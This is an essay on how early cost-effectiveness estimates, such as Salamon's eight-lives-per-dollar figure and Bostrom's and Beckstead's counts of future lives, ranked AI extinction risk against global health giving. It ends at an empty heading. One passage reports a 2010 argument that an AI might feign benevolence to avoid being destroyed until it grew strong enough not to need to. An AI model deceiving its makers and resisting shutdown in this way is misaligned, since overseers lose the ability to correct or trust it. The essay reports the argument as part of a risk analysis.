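# How early cost-effectiveness comparisons shaped AI risk's place among philanthropic causes

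## Who was comparing causes, and with what tools

Between about 2008 and 2015, a small circle of researchers, charity evaluators and donors tried to work out whether a donation to reduce risks from artificial intelligence (AI) did more good than one to global health, research on aging or climate change. They were concerned with existential risk from AI, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. They usually gave their answers as cost-effectiveness estimates, which measure the good done for an amount of money, and many of the inputs were guesses. GiveWell, the best known of the evaluators, declined to recommend the main charity working on AI risk. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that grew out of GiveWell, nevertheless became one of the field's largest funders, and people disagree about how much the early estimates contributed to that.

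### The organisations

The charity was the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), which took the name Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. According to Wikipedia's *Singularity Institute* (2011), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 with the internet entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins. It worked on the theory of "Friendly AI", AI with benevolent motives that stay stable as the system improves itself, and ran an annual conference, the Singularity Summit. It was small, with revenue of $426,000 in 2008 and $628,000 in 2009 and three people on salary in each year, according to *SIAI vs. FHI achievements, 2008-2010* (Sotala, 2011). It also depended on very few donors. Three gave a total of $323,000 in 2007, according to *SIAI—An Examination* (2011), a prospective donor's reading of the tax filings.

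The Institute wanted a comparison that would persuade people who did not already share its worries to donate. Its research fellow Anna Salamon closed the 2009 Summit with a back-of-the-envelope calculation of what was at stake in AI. The New Atlantis (2009) reported that she concluded people should fund AI research and the Institute. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, 2010), the Institute's summary of its case, ends its list of plans with a request for cost-benefit analyses of ways to reduce the risk.

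The organisation most similar to it was the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded at the University of Oxford in 2005 (EA Forum, *Future of Humanity Institute*) and which closed in 2024. FHI had roughly $711,000 for the year to September 2009, about half from an Oxford research school and half from donors. Its staff studied a wider range of subjects, including human enhancement, and the useful comparison for them was between catastrophes. But the two organisations also competed for donations from people who already cared about such risks. Sotala wrote the 2011 post to decide which of them should get a personal donation.

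That post appeared on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and decision-making that opened in 2009 and for which both institutes claimed credit. Its users shared a vocabulary drawn from Yudkowsky's essays, which ran to about a million words, and the site had received over a million visitors by the end of 2010. The users were mostly asking where to send their own money, and much of the comparing took place in the comment threads.

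GiveWell's founders, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, were working at the hedge fund Bridgewater when they began looking for charities to give to. They asked about 60 charities what they did with donors' money and what evidence they had that it helped people. According to *Giving Well* (Gunther, 2015), most did not or could not answer. In 2007 the two left their jobs, raised $300,000 from former coworkers and set up GiveWell to do the research themselves. They hoped for what GiveWell describes as a market that rewards charities for their ability to help people and not only for their marketing. They compared charities to find a few they could recommend to strangers, and made their reasoning public.

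Two Oxford groups faced the same question in advising individuals. Giving What We Can, which the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill launched in 2009, asked members to pledge at least a tenth of their income to the charities that would do the most good, so it had to identify those charities. It began with global poverty. 80,000 Hours, which MacAskill and Benjamin Todd started in 2011, advised people on careers (the name is a rough count of the hours in a working life) and needed a ranking of problems worth working on. An employee of the Singularity Institute, commenting under Sotala's post, listed "behind-the-scenes work" with both groups among the Institute's achievements and said it had encouraged people in this kind of philanthropy to take existential risk seriously. The employee had an interest in saying so, but the remark is early evidence that the argument spread through personal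 contact as well as published estimates.

### The argument donors met around 2008

Little had been written about AI as a global risk when Yudkowsky (2006) drafted a book chapter on it, and he wrote in the draft that he had found no major works on the subject to cite. The chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, appeared in Oxford University Press's collection *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) and became the standard reference for the Institute's position.

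Yudkowsky argues that people make a mistake when they consult their own feelings to guess what an AI would want. He compares this to the covers of pulp science fiction magazines, which used to show a monstrous alien carrying off a woman in a torn dress, as though a creature with a separate evolutionary history would find her attractive. Consulting our own feelings works for predicting other humans because evolution gave all humans much the same mental equipment. The term "artificial intelligence" covers all the other kinds of mind that could exist, and two AI designs might have less in common with each other than a person has with a petunia.

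He then discusses the power that intelligence gives. The relevant contrast is between humans and mice, rather than between Einstein and an ordinary person, which is what people think of when they hear "intelligence". On a scale that starts with the amoeba, the gap between the village idiot and Einstein hardly shows. Humans came to dominate other species with tools they invented, despite having no great advantage in claws or teeth. A system as far beyond people as people are beyond mice would have options that nobody can list in advance.

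The worry was about a system far more capable than people, pursuing goals that are not ours. Such a system could threaten humans without hating them because, as Yudkowsky and colleagues put it in 2010, humans need energy and materials to stay alive, and an AI may have other uses for those resources. They added that it might act benevolently to keep its makers from destroying it, until it was strong enough not to need to. The change might also come too quickly for anyone to correct, they wrote, because by the time somebody writes the right software, there could be enough spare hardware to run many copies of it at high speed. They conceded that progress might instead slow down once the easiest improvements had been made.

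In her opening talk at the October 2009 Summit, *Shaping the intelligence explosion*, Salamon made the same case in four claims. She argued that intelligence can radically transform the world, that an "intelligence explosion", in which smart systems build smarter ones, may be sudden, that an uncontrolled explosion would kill us, and that a controlled one could save us. The last claim matters most to a donor because money could not change an outcome that was fixed in advance, as the Institute itself said. Salamon based her hope on an engineering analogy that Yudkowsky had also used. A bridge builder cannot predict whether an arbitrary structure will stand but can design one that will. In the same way, researchers would need to understand only the mind they meant to build.

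Wood (2009) noted in *Shaping the intelligence explosion*, a blog report of the talk, that its claims do not depend on specific technological details. Salamon presented this generality as a strength, but it made Karnofsky uneasy. In a comment under GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), he complained that most arguments for focusing on existential risk would sound equally good whatever the facts about the world, and whatever the project or its staff. He agreed that AI carried enormous risks and that people were wrong to laugh off the discussion. But his complaint is fair where donations are concerned. The claim that most possible minds would be dangerous does not settle how likely engineers are to build a dangerous one, because engineers do not pick minds at random. It settles even less about whether a given charity with three paid staff can change the odds.

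### A cause without results

Yudkowsky acknowledged the lack of data on AI risk. Researchers can use statistics to estimate a small annual probability of asteroid strikes, and precise models to rule out some accidents in physics experiments, but they have neither for AI. He thought this made AI catastrophes more worrisome. A donor could just as reasonably see it as a reason to give elsewhere, and around 2008 donors were beginning to have alternatives.

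Until then few people had asked charities for their results. A donor comparing two charities could look up how much each spent on overhead, but that shows little about whether anyone is better off. By December 2007 the sector's trade paper, The Chronicle of Philanthropy, was covering efforts to judge charities by their results. It ran *A Quest for the Best* (2007), a profile of GiveWell, alongside a piece headlined "Donors Seek Better Charity Evaluations". A charity that handed out bed nets or vaccines could, at least in principle, measure its results by counting deaths before and after. The Singularity Institute aimed to prevent a catastrophe that might be decades away, and if the catastrophe never happened, nobody would be able to tell whether the Institute had prevented it.

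Sympathetic donors judged the organisations by what they could count. Sotala found 15 papers from the Singularity Institute for 2008 to 2010, with one citation among them. FHI had highlighted 22 journal articles with 59 citations, although 39 of those went to a single article on cognitive enhancement, which has little to do with extinction. Sotala thought FHI's record looked a lot more impressive, but allowed that Yudkowsky's essays might have mattered more than all the papers of both institutes together, and that this was very hard to quantify. *SIAI—An Examination* covers eight years of accounts, approves of the Summit for covering its costs, and raises the question of how donors could verify the value of the core research. Its author decided to donate anyway. Citations and conference surpluses are evidence that an organisation is busy and competent, but they cannot be compared with the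 number of children saved from dying of malaria.

When a commenter told Karnofsky that Friendly AI was "not amenable" to GiveWell's standard methodology, he agreed. He also thought that projects that should produce tangible results in the short or medium term are more accountable and more likely to succeed, because real-world feedback can correct them. Anyone who wanted to rank work on AI risk alongside vaccines therefore had to estimate its effects.

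### Expected value, the marginal dollar and units of health

The expected value of an action is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A marginal dollar is the next dollar given, and its effect can differ greatly from the average effect of the dollars already given. Health economists supplied two units, the QALY (quality-adjusted life year), which is a year of healthy life gained, and the DALY (disability-adjusted life year), which is a year of healthy life lost to illness or early death.

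A hypothetical charity has spent $1,000,000 vaccinating 100,000 children in towns, at $10 a child, against a disease that would have killed one in 500 of them. It has averted about 200 deaths at $5,000 each. Every child in the towns is now vaccinated, and the next children live in remote villages, where each vaccination costs $40. Another $10,000 pays for 250 vaccinations and averts 250 × 1/500 = 0.5 expected deaths. The money may save no children, one, or occasionally more; 0.5 is the average over many such gambles. The marginal cost of saving a life is therefore $20,000, and a donor deciding today should ignore the earlier average of $5,000.

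If each child who dies loses 60 years of healthy life, the same $10,000 averts 30 DALYs from early death, at about $333 each. Suppose the disease also leaves some survivors deaf, and a year lived with deafness counts as 0.8 of a healthy year. Preventing 60 years of deafness in one child then gains 60 × 0.2 = 12 QALYs, which a count of deaths would not include.

In the vaccine example, the marginal dollar does less than the average one. Supporters of the Singularity Institute believed the reverse was true of AI, because so few people worked on the problem that small sums could still achieve a lot. The investor Peter Thiel, the institute's largest donor, talked about it as if it were a start-up. His key question, which the Singularity Institute (2011) reprinted in a fundraising appeal, was "What's the amount of leverage you get as an investor?" Effective altruists later included the same idea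 in the three-factor model, which ranks causes by scale, neglectedness and tractability.

### The calculation

For AI risk these tools combine into one short formula:

good done by the next dollar = value at stake × reduction in the probability of catastrophe that the dollar buys

The result then needs a correction for how far anyone can trust it.

The philosopher Nick Beckstead offered some figures in the comments under GiveWell's 2010 post. Counting only the roughly seven billion people then alive, he estimated that cutting the risk by one percentage point would save 70 million expected lives. He also found it plausible, though he said he could not show it, that a lifetime of effective donations could cut the risk by one in a billion. He was asking whether odds that small are worth acting on at all, and did not calculate the expected lives saved, which would be seven. A donor who gave $200,000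 over a career to the hypothetical vaccine charity, at $20,000 a life, would save ten lives.

On those inputs, the two causes are about equally cost-effective. If the probability is one in a million instead of one in a billion, AI risk is 700 times as cost-effective. If it is one in a trillion, the lifetime of giving saves less than a hundredth of a life in expectation. The 2008 argument gives donors no way to choose among these probabilities.

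The correction for trust matters because a formula with such loose inputs can produce almost any result. Salamon's version gave about eight lives saved per dollar. In the comments on the 2011 appeal, one reader wrote that they would donate to the Institute if this figure was true. Another thought that a back-of-the-envelope calculation with such a result was probably wrong. This second reader was informally making what statisticians call a Bayesian adjustment, which means moving a rough estimate towards what one believed beforehand, and moving it further the less reliable the estimate is. The size of the adjustment is a judgement, and a donor who makes it large enough can cancel any result.

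Beckstead's figure for the value at stake, seven billion lives, can come from a census, but it leaves out everyone who would be born later if humanity survived. Health economists had little reason to consider these people, because a vaccine programme does not determine whether there will be future generations. Extinction would prevent those generations, so a donor who counts them can scale up the seven lives according to how many people the future might hold.

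## Counting the lives at stake: people alive now or all future people

Beckstead's figure of 70 million expected lives per percentage point of risk counts only people alive now. Including everyone who might live later would multiply it by at least a million, and possibly by 10^40 or more, based on Nick Bostrom's estimates.

The case for counting all future people usually starts from a thought experiment that the philosopher Derek Parfit published in 1984 and Bostrom (2013) quotes at length in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. Parfit compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. He believed that most people see the greater difference between peace and the war with survivors. He thought the difference between the two wars was far greater, because civilisation is only a few thousand years old and the Earth will stay habitable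 for at least another billion. Someone who counts only people alive now has to disagree, because with seven billion alive, killing the last 1% adds 70 million deaths to 6.93 billion.

### People alive now

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated that sudden extinction would take an average of 40 years from each of six billion people, or 240 billion years of life. Gregory Lewis's *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* (2018) reaches almost the same total from later data. It assumes 7.6 billion people with a mean age of 38 and a life expectancy of 70.5, who would lose 32.5 years each on average, or 247 billion years in total.

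Removing one percentage point of risk is then worth about 2.5 billion years of life. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) takes GiveWell's estimate that $5,000 spent on bed nets could save a life and derives a benchmark of about $100 per year of life. At that price, 2.5 billion years would cost $250 billion, if health charities could absorb that much. A donor who counts only present people should therefore prefer work on AI risk if it can reduce the risk for less than $250 billion per percentage point.

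In 2003 Bostrom thought this way of counting made extinction a disaster on roughly the scale of world poverty, hunger and disease. Someone who counted this way should treat existential risk as very important but not as overriding everything else, and would need detailed calculations to decide where to give.

### Everyone who might live later

*Astronomical Waste* begins by estimating how many potential lives are lost for each century that an advanced civilisation delays settling the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. Bostrom supposes that such a civilisation could settle the whole supercluster, which he takes to contain about 10¹³ stars. A computer built around one star might perform 10⁴² operations a second, and simulating a human brain might take 10¹⁷. That gives 10²⁵ minds per star and 10³⁸ in the supercluster, so about 10³⁸ potential lives are lost per century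 of delay. For readers who doubt that simulated minds are possible, he substitutes ten billion biological humans per star. Each second of delay then still loses more than ten trillion potential lives.

Bostrom concludes that safety matters far more than speed, although this argument appears to favour faster technology. Galaxies last for billions of years, but people could plausibly change the date of settlement by decades at most. One per cent of a billion years is ten million years, so a one-percentage-point cut in existential risk is worth a delay of over ten million years.

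The 2013 paper starts with a more modest future, in which a billion people can live on Earth at any time for another billion years. If each lives for a century, there will be 10¹⁶ lives, and cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point saves 100 million lives in expectation. Bostrom also gives two larger figures, 10³⁴ years of biological life if humanity spreads through the accessible universe and 10⁵⁴ years of experience if most minds are digital. He allows only a 1% chance that the digital figure, equal to 10⁵² lives, is right, and considers a risk reduction of a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point. The paper gives the result as a hundred billion times a billion lives, or 10²⁰, but multiplying these inputs gives 10⁵² × 10⁻² × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰. The printed figure is too low by a factor of ten billion, and correcting it doesn't change his conclusion.

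All these totals depend on assumptions about value that Bostrom states openly: lives are usually good, two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and it makes no difference when a life takes place or whether the person already exists.

Matheny (2007) used this kind of counting to estimate cost-effectiveness in *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*. He argued that preventing an unlikely extinction could have a high expected value because it preserves all future lives. His example was asteroid impacts, whose frequency astronomers can estimate. The chance that an asteroid ten kilometres across will hit the Earth is roughly one in a million per century. If such an impact always killed everyone, the expected loss each century would be 7,000 of the people now alive, or ten billion lives using Bostrom's lowest estimate of future lives. Newberry later built on Matheny's estimate in *How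 cost effective are efforts to detect near Earth Objects*. MacAskill and the philosopher Hilary Greaves have estimated that the asteroid searches of the 1980s and 1990s had an expected cost of fourteen cents per life saved. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), they count Bostrom and Beckstead as their forerunners.

Beckstead gave the argument its fullest defence of the period in his doctoral thesis at Rutgers University. He knew at first hand how several of the organisations compared causes. By then he had been director of research at Giving What We Can and a summer analyst at GiveWell, and had just joined the Future of Humanity Institute (Muehlhauser 2013, *Nick Beckstead on the Importance of the Far Future*).

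Beckstead (2013), in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, estimates the expected length of humanity's future. He thinks it would be overconfident to give humanity, including any worthwhile successors, less than a 1% chance of lasting another billion years. If it does last that long, he gives it at least a 1% chance of spreading to other stars and lasting 100 trillion years, as long as the longest-lived stars burn. The expected future is then at least 1% × 1% × 100 trillion = 10 billion years, so reducing existential risk by one in a million adds 10,000 expected years, or 100 centuries. Beckstead compares this with making the present century go twice as well worldwide, which would add the value of one century, a hundredth of what the risk reduction adds.

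He did not conclude that everyone should work on preventing extinction, because a lasting improvement in values or institutions might make the whole future a millionth better and be easier to bring about. He also wrote that he was not very confident in his thesis, but believed most thoughtful people gave it too little credence.

### What the choice does to a ranking

At $5,000 per life, a billion dollars given to health charities saves 200,000 people. The table shows how much the same billion would have to reduce the risk of extinction to do as much good, using Bostrom's 2013 figures for how many people could live in the future and assuming each life lasts 100 years.

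| Whose lives count | Lives at stake | Expected lives saved by a one-in-a-billion cut in risk | Cut in risk that equals 200,000 lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alive in 2010 | 7 × 10⁹ | 7 | 1 in 35,000 |
| Future people, on Earth only | 10¹⁶ | 10 million | 1 in 50 billion |
| Future people, biological, in space | 10³² | 10²³ | 1 in 5 × 10²⁶ |
| Future people, mostly digital | 10⁵² | 10⁴³ | 1 in 5 × 10⁴⁶ |

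A donor using the first row needs a fairly good estimate of what the money achieves, since reducing the risk by one in 10,000 would beat the health charities and reducing it by one in 100,000 would not. With future people included, almost any reduction that a donor finds credible beats any health programme, whether the programme saves a life for $5,000 or $50.

People who counted all future people therefore argued about probability instead of stakes. In the 2010 discussion on GiveWell's blog, the commenter Paul Crowley asked whether anyone who valued total utility could think a charity helping people alive now was as good as one that reduced existential risk even slightly. Karnofsky agreed with the point as worded and added that he valued future generations. But he thought it fell far short of showing that people should give to existential risk charities, because he had not heard of a project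 that he believed would have a non-negligible positive effect on survival. Another commenter, Ian Turner, asked what would follow if a charity's attempt to reduce the risk ended life instead. That possibility becomes more serious as the stakes grow, because counting more future lives multiplies the harm as well as the benefit.

Counting future people also multiplies the value of preventing extinction by the same factor, whatever the cause. This can put AI and asteroids above malaria, but which of the two ranks higher depends entirely on how likely each catastrophe is and how much a donor can do about it.

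### Discounting, and people who may never exist

Many economists give a benefit less weight the later it comes. At a discount rate of 5% a year, an endless future with a constant population is worth only about as much as 20 years at present, so a billion-year future on Earth adds almost nothing to the total. Beckstead replies with Parfit's example of someone who buries broken glass in a forest, where a child steps on it either 10 or 110 years later. The injury is the same, but at a 5% rate the earlier one counts as over a hundred times as bad.

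Beckstead also answers two arguments for discounting. Some economists say that governments should respect people's preference for the present. He replies that this concerns what governments should do once people have decided, while he is asking what people should decide. Others, including the judge Richard Posner, warn that without a discount we would have to sacrifice far too much for later generations. Beckstead would rather limit how much morality can demand of anyone than say that a child's injury matters less because it happens later.

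Discounting would not necessarily defeat Bostrom's larger numbers either. On his figures, a single star could support 10²⁵ digital minds. If those minds existed 500 years from now, a 5% annual discount rate would reduce their value to that of about 2.5 × 10¹⁴ people today, more than 30,000 times the present population. Someone who favors discounting would then have to argue about whether digital minds are possible and how soon they might come.

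A different objection is that a person who is never born loses nothing. Beckstead, Singer and Wage describe this view in an essay on extinction as the claim that bringing new people into existence cannot be a benefit, however good their lives. Philosophers call such views person-affecting. The usual argument for them has two premises: an outcome can be better only if it is better for somebody, and existing cannot be better for a person than never existing, since if they never existed there would be nobody to be worse off. If both are true, adding a happy person does not make the world better.

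In his thesis, Beckstead objects that the same reasoning implies it would not be worse to conceive a child who was certain to live a few years in unrelievable pain, since never existing could not have been better for that child. Almost nobody accepts this. A defender can say that bad lives count against an outcome while good lives do not count in its favour, but nothing in the original argument justifies treating them differently. Moderate versions of the view give possible people some weight. Even at a thousandth of full weight, 10¹⁶ future lives outweigh everyone alive today by more than a thousand to one.

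I think Beckstead's objection to the argument is strong, but a donor can hold the strict view without relying on that argument, and for that donor the first row of the table still applies.

Bostrom pointed out in 2003 that even this donor might have a great deal to gain. If there is a 1% chance that some people now alive will survive to enjoy a settled universe, they would each lose far more than 40 years to extinction. This donor would want technology to arrive quickly as well as safely, since people who die of old age before it arrives would miss the benefit.

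Other reasons to care about extinction do not depend on adding up lives. Bostrom quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who held that people owe some loyalty to the future of humanity as a shared project. This loyalty gives donors a reason to act, but it doesn't provide a number to use in the formula.

### Ordinary aid also reaches the future

The comparison so far credits a health charity only with the lives it saves directly. Beckstead points out that curing a child of blindness may also give the parents more free time and let the child grow up to earn more and help other people, who help others in turn. Karnofsky similarly said in 2010 that a project on existential risk should do more for humanity's survival than "everyday good works", which add to the world's resources and skills.

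Beckstead illustrates the possible size of these ripple effects with what he calls a speculative calculation. Suppose that over the next century there is a 1% chance of war between major nuclear powers, a 1% chance that such a war becomes a major nuclear war, and a 1% chance that this ends in extinction. If faster development shortened the dangerous period from 100 years to 99, the one-in-a-million risk of extinction would fall by a hundredth, or 10⁻⁸. With ten billion expected years of civilisation at stake, that reduction adds 100 years in expectation. He accepts that someone else could produce an equally plausible calculation in which faster development takes away 100 years, but he doubts that the effects cancel exactly.

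Aid therefore gets the same enormous multiplier as work on AI, and which does more good depends on how much each reduces existential risk. The gap between them may be large or small, but it is no longer astronomical. This does not clearly favour health charities, though. Beckstead notes that saving a life in a rich country may have substantially larger ripple effects than saving one in a poor country, which would support the opposite of what GiveWell and Giving What We Can were advising.

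### Continuing risk and a shorter future

Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that all future lives count equally, but disputes how many there will be. Bostrom's 10¹⁶ lives require humanity to survive for ten million centuries. For humanity to have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting that long, the risk of extinction must be below about two in a million per century. Many people who worry about existential risk put it at 15 to 20% for this century alone.

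Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* (2023) sets out the simplest model. Each century has the same value *v* and the same risk *r*, so that

expected value of the future = *v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

If existential risk is 20% in every century, the expected future is four centuries long. Removing all of this century's risk would raise the chance of surviving it from 80% to 100%, which would lengthen the expected future by a quarter, to five centuries. With Bostrom's assumption of a billion people living a hundred years each, the expected future contains four billion lives instead of 10¹⁶. Cutting this century's risk from 20% to 19% would then save 50 million expected lives, fewer than the 70 million that Beckstead reached by counting only people alive now. With a constant population of ten billion, the same cut would save 500 million.

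In this model, removing one percentage point of risk is worth less when the risk is higher, because the people it saves will probably face another catastrophe soon. Growth in the value of later centuries adds much only if those centuries are fairly safe. If a century's value rises with the square of time, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 4.5 times the value of the present century when the risk is 20% per century, and about five million times when it is 0.02%.

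These corrections can reverse a ranking. Thorstad reworks an estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who found in one of their models that a $250 billion programme against biological catastrophes would save a year of life for $18 to $50. If the background risk is 20% and the programme lowers biological risk only in this century, the cost rises to between $35,000 and $100,000 per year of life. His benchmark for health charities is $100. He adds that populations may shrink. The economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears project only 20 to 30 billion future births if fertility settles at 1.66 children per woman, even with no catastrophe.

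The main reply is that the risk may not stay constant. Thorstad's name for this is the time of perils hypothesis, which holds that danger is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives the next few centuries. Bostrom gives reasons to expect this fall: a disaster on one planet could not destroy a civilisation spread over many, few dangerous technologies would remain to be discovered, and superintelligent advisers could foresee threats. The Singularity Institute's hope that a controlled intelligence explosion would save humanity also fits this hypothesis.

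If this is right, the numbers change sharply. Suppose the risk falls to one in 10,000 per century after this one. The future beyond this century would then last about 10,000 centuries in expectation, so cutting today's risk by one percentage point would be worth 100 centuries, or 100 billion lives at Bostrom's population. Even if a donor gives this scenario only a 1% chance, it adds a billion expected lives, 20 times the 50 million in Thorstad's constant-risk case. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* argues that a hundredfold reduction in value would still leave risk reduction far ahead of short-term aid, and that only extreme confidence could rule out a future with almost no risk.

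Thorstad is right that expecting a long future requires an argument, and that 10¹⁶ is not a conservative figure. But his model justifies ignoring future people only if the chance of lasting safety is very small. The result depends on how much weight a donor gives to an unlikely but enormous success. Beckstead discusses this problem in his thesis under the name of fanaticism, but does not solve it.

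### A case from present lives alone

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones avoids the dispute by counting only people alive now. He starts from the figure of about $10 million that American agencies use for the value of a life when they assess safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth 1% of $10 million, or $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of a year's GDP facing a mortality risk of around 0.3%.

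How much to spend also depends on what the money achieves. In Jones's baseline, AI brings a 1% risk of extinction after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Since most of the inputs are uncertain, Jones also ran ten million simulations with values drawn from wide ranges. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the simulations, because the risk was low or money did little to reduce it. Giving weight to one future generation the size of the present one raises the best level of spending in the baseline from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP.

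These results come from a March 2025 draft, and its baseline is hard to reconcile with its own inputs. In the baseline, spending a year's GDP, or $85,000 a person, lowers the risk by a quarter of a percentage point, which is worth $25,000 a person at $10 million a life. Even the first dollars spent, which reduce the risk most, return only about 40 cents each. The model appears to compare ten years of spending with a value of life measured in single years of consumption, which makes the spending look about ten times as worthwhile as it is. The willingness to pay $100,000 does not depend on this step, but the case for heavy spending requires cheaper ways to reduce the risk than the baseline assumes.

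Donors have a further reason for caution, since they can save a life through a health charity for about $5,000. The $10 million figure measures what Americans will pay for their own safety, and a donor could save 2,000 people from malaria for that sum. An AI programme would protect the rest of the world too, and there are about 24 people in the world for every American. A programme that only just justified its cost to Americans would therefore save lives at about $420,000 each worldwide, still more than 80 times the cost with bed nets. However, that is the most Jones's reasoning would justify paying, and the actual cost could be far lower where hardly anyone has yet spent money on the problem.

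## Lives saved per dollar: AI risk against global health

At the 2009 Singularity Summit, Anna Salamon calculated that eight lives could be saved per dollar, or one for every 12.5 cents, even counting only people alive at the time. In the same year GiveWell estimated that VillageReach, a charity that helps rural clinics keep vaccines in stock, would save lives for under $1,000 each, about 8,000 times as much. Salamon later said that her estimate had fallen, and GiveWell's estimates of the cost of saving a life rose about fivefold.

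### Salamon's calculation

Her talk, *How much it matters to know what matters*, was largely about making rough estimates before deciding how to spend time or money. The New Atlantis reported that she complained that people spend years in medical school because they like the role of doctor, without first doing some basic research on salaries. Before turning to AI, she told her listeners to write their estimates down and not to trust them too much.

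A LessWrong user who had followed the talk set out her inputs in a post, *Back of the envelope calculations around the singularity*. There were four:

- an 80% chance that someone builds AI before humanity dies out in some other way
- an 80% chance that AI without safeguards kills us
- a 40% chance that people manage to build safeguards
- a 30% chance that current work is what saves us

Salamon's four inputs multiply to 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 7.7%, which she gave as 7%. This is the chance that work already under way saves humanity, as the post's author explained to a confused commenter. The first two inputs give a 64% chance that AI would kill everyone if nobody built safeguards, and a 40% chance of safeguards lowers that to 38%. The last input is the share of successes due to current work, 30%. The reporter for The New Atlantis guessed that the 7% was the chance of the world ending, which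 Salamon's inputs put at 38%.

Seven per cent of seven billion people is 490 million lives, which Salamon then divided up by time and funding. According to a transcript that a reader quoted under the Singularity Institute's 2011 appeal, she valued half a day of someone's time at 800 lives and then said, "Per $100 of funding, also something like 800 lives." A slide showed the same figures.

These accounts omit the total cost she divided by, but her result implies it. At eight lives per dollar, saving 490 million lives would cost about $61 million, and each dollar would raise the chance of survival by about 1.1 in a billion. At 800 lives per half-day, saving the same number would take 612,500 half-days, or roughly 1,200 working years. Both totals would fit a project that pays people $50,000 a year, with the benefit spread evenly over the cost. That is a guess at her method, but if it is right,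 her figure was an average, not a marginal one. The $61 million is also nearly a hundred times the Singularity Institute's 2009 income, so "current work" must have meant either much more than the Institute's work or the work of a far larger Institute.

Salamon told the audience that she had discussed the estimate with many people and that the bargain seemed robust. She said the number of lives saved per dollar might be ten times lower if AI improved gradually instead of suddenly. She had a point about the four probabilities, since cutting each to a tenth would divide the lives saved per dollar by 10,000 and still give a cost of $1,250 a life, not far from GiveWell's figure for VillageReach. But the fourth probability could easily be wrong by much more than a factor of ten. If current work had one chance in 100,000 of making the difference, instead of 30%, that change alone would raise the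 cost to $3,750 a life, and nothing in the talk's arithmetic shows why 30% is the better number.

The user who posted the inputs accepted them, but only for a world where intelligence follows from a few clean principles and researchers can prove that a design is safe. The post gives that world a 20% chance. It gives a 60% chance to a messier world, where intelligence depends on trial and error, and uses lower inputs there of 70%, 80%, 30% and 20%, which multiply to about 3%. Weighted by how likely each world is, the two matter about equally (1.4% and 1.8% in the post's rounding), but they call for different research. The Institute was working on clean designs and, in the user's view, discouraging work on messy ones, so a donation to it might do slight harm if the world turned out to be messy. Multiplying four probabilities of success can't account for such harm, because the product is never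 negative. One reply was that most academics already worked on messy AI, so an extra researcher would probably add more by working on clean designs.

Others drew conclusions that the Institute would not have welcomed. A commenter built a calculator with Salamon's numbers as the defaults and found that almost any research on existential risk gave huge returns, although AI had the advantage that success would also solve the other risks. *Yet More Thoughts on the Singularity Summit*, a post from the Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, called her conclusion "absolutely correct" and took it to mean that people should put more effort into both AI and nanotechnology. It also argued that humans make such poor decisions that society should develop AI as fast as possible, and objected that Salamon had left out the value of the AIs' own lives.

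### How the figure spread, and its revision

The number spread more widely than the warnings attached to it. In one LessWrong discussion, two users tried to remember where they had heard it. One recalled that Salamon had estimated eight lives saved per dollar donated, "no doubt impressively caveated", but neither could find the source.

Another user, who was waiting for a written version of the argument, also suspected that such a high figure was probably wrong, and guessed that research with unlimited funding could cut total existential risk by only about 1%. The reply was that nobody should be 97% confident of having so little control over the future. This is a good reply, since a 3% chance of being able to remove half the risk gives an expected reduction of 1.5 percentage points, which is more than the sceptic's estimate. But the total that research could achieve matters less than either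 of them seems to have assumed, because a donor also has to know what it would cost. One percentage point is 70 million lives. If that reduction cost $61 million, each life would cost 87 cents, and the total would have to reach $70 billion before each life cost $1,000.

In September 2013 Alexander Kruel, a persistent critic of the Institute, included the figure on a web page of numbers about the organisation, by then called MIRI. He attributed to Salamon the claim that a dollar donated to MIRI saved eight lives. Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's executive director, objected that this left out important context, because Salamon had said "Don't trust this calculation too much" and had advised people to recalculate more carefully if the stakes looked high. He also thought the estimate was much less robust than she had said.

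Salamon agreed with him. She wrote that the issue seemed more complicated to her than it had in 2009, and that she would no longer call a particular calculation robust. Her estimate of what a donation could do about AI risk was lower, "though still high". She gave no new figure, although a reader had suggested that even a range as loose as "between $1 and $50 per life saved" would be interesting.

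Kruel's defenders and critics kept arguing over whether he had misrepresented Salamon. One commenter pointed out that the estimate concerned the value of AI turning out well, and that MIRI studied only one way to bring this about, so a dollar to MIRI was not the same as a dollar towards that outcome. This is correct, and it is a serious problem for anyone using the figure to choose a charity. It is a weaker defence of the talk, because Salamon had estimated lives saved per $100 of funding at the Institute's own conference and ended by asking people to fund AI research and the Institute, which gave listeners good reason to connect the two. Another commenter accused her of making up numbers and multiplying them to get a self-serving result. Her warning not to trust the calculation answers part of this charge, but she had almost immediately assured listeners that the bargain was robust.

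### Two estimates from the forum

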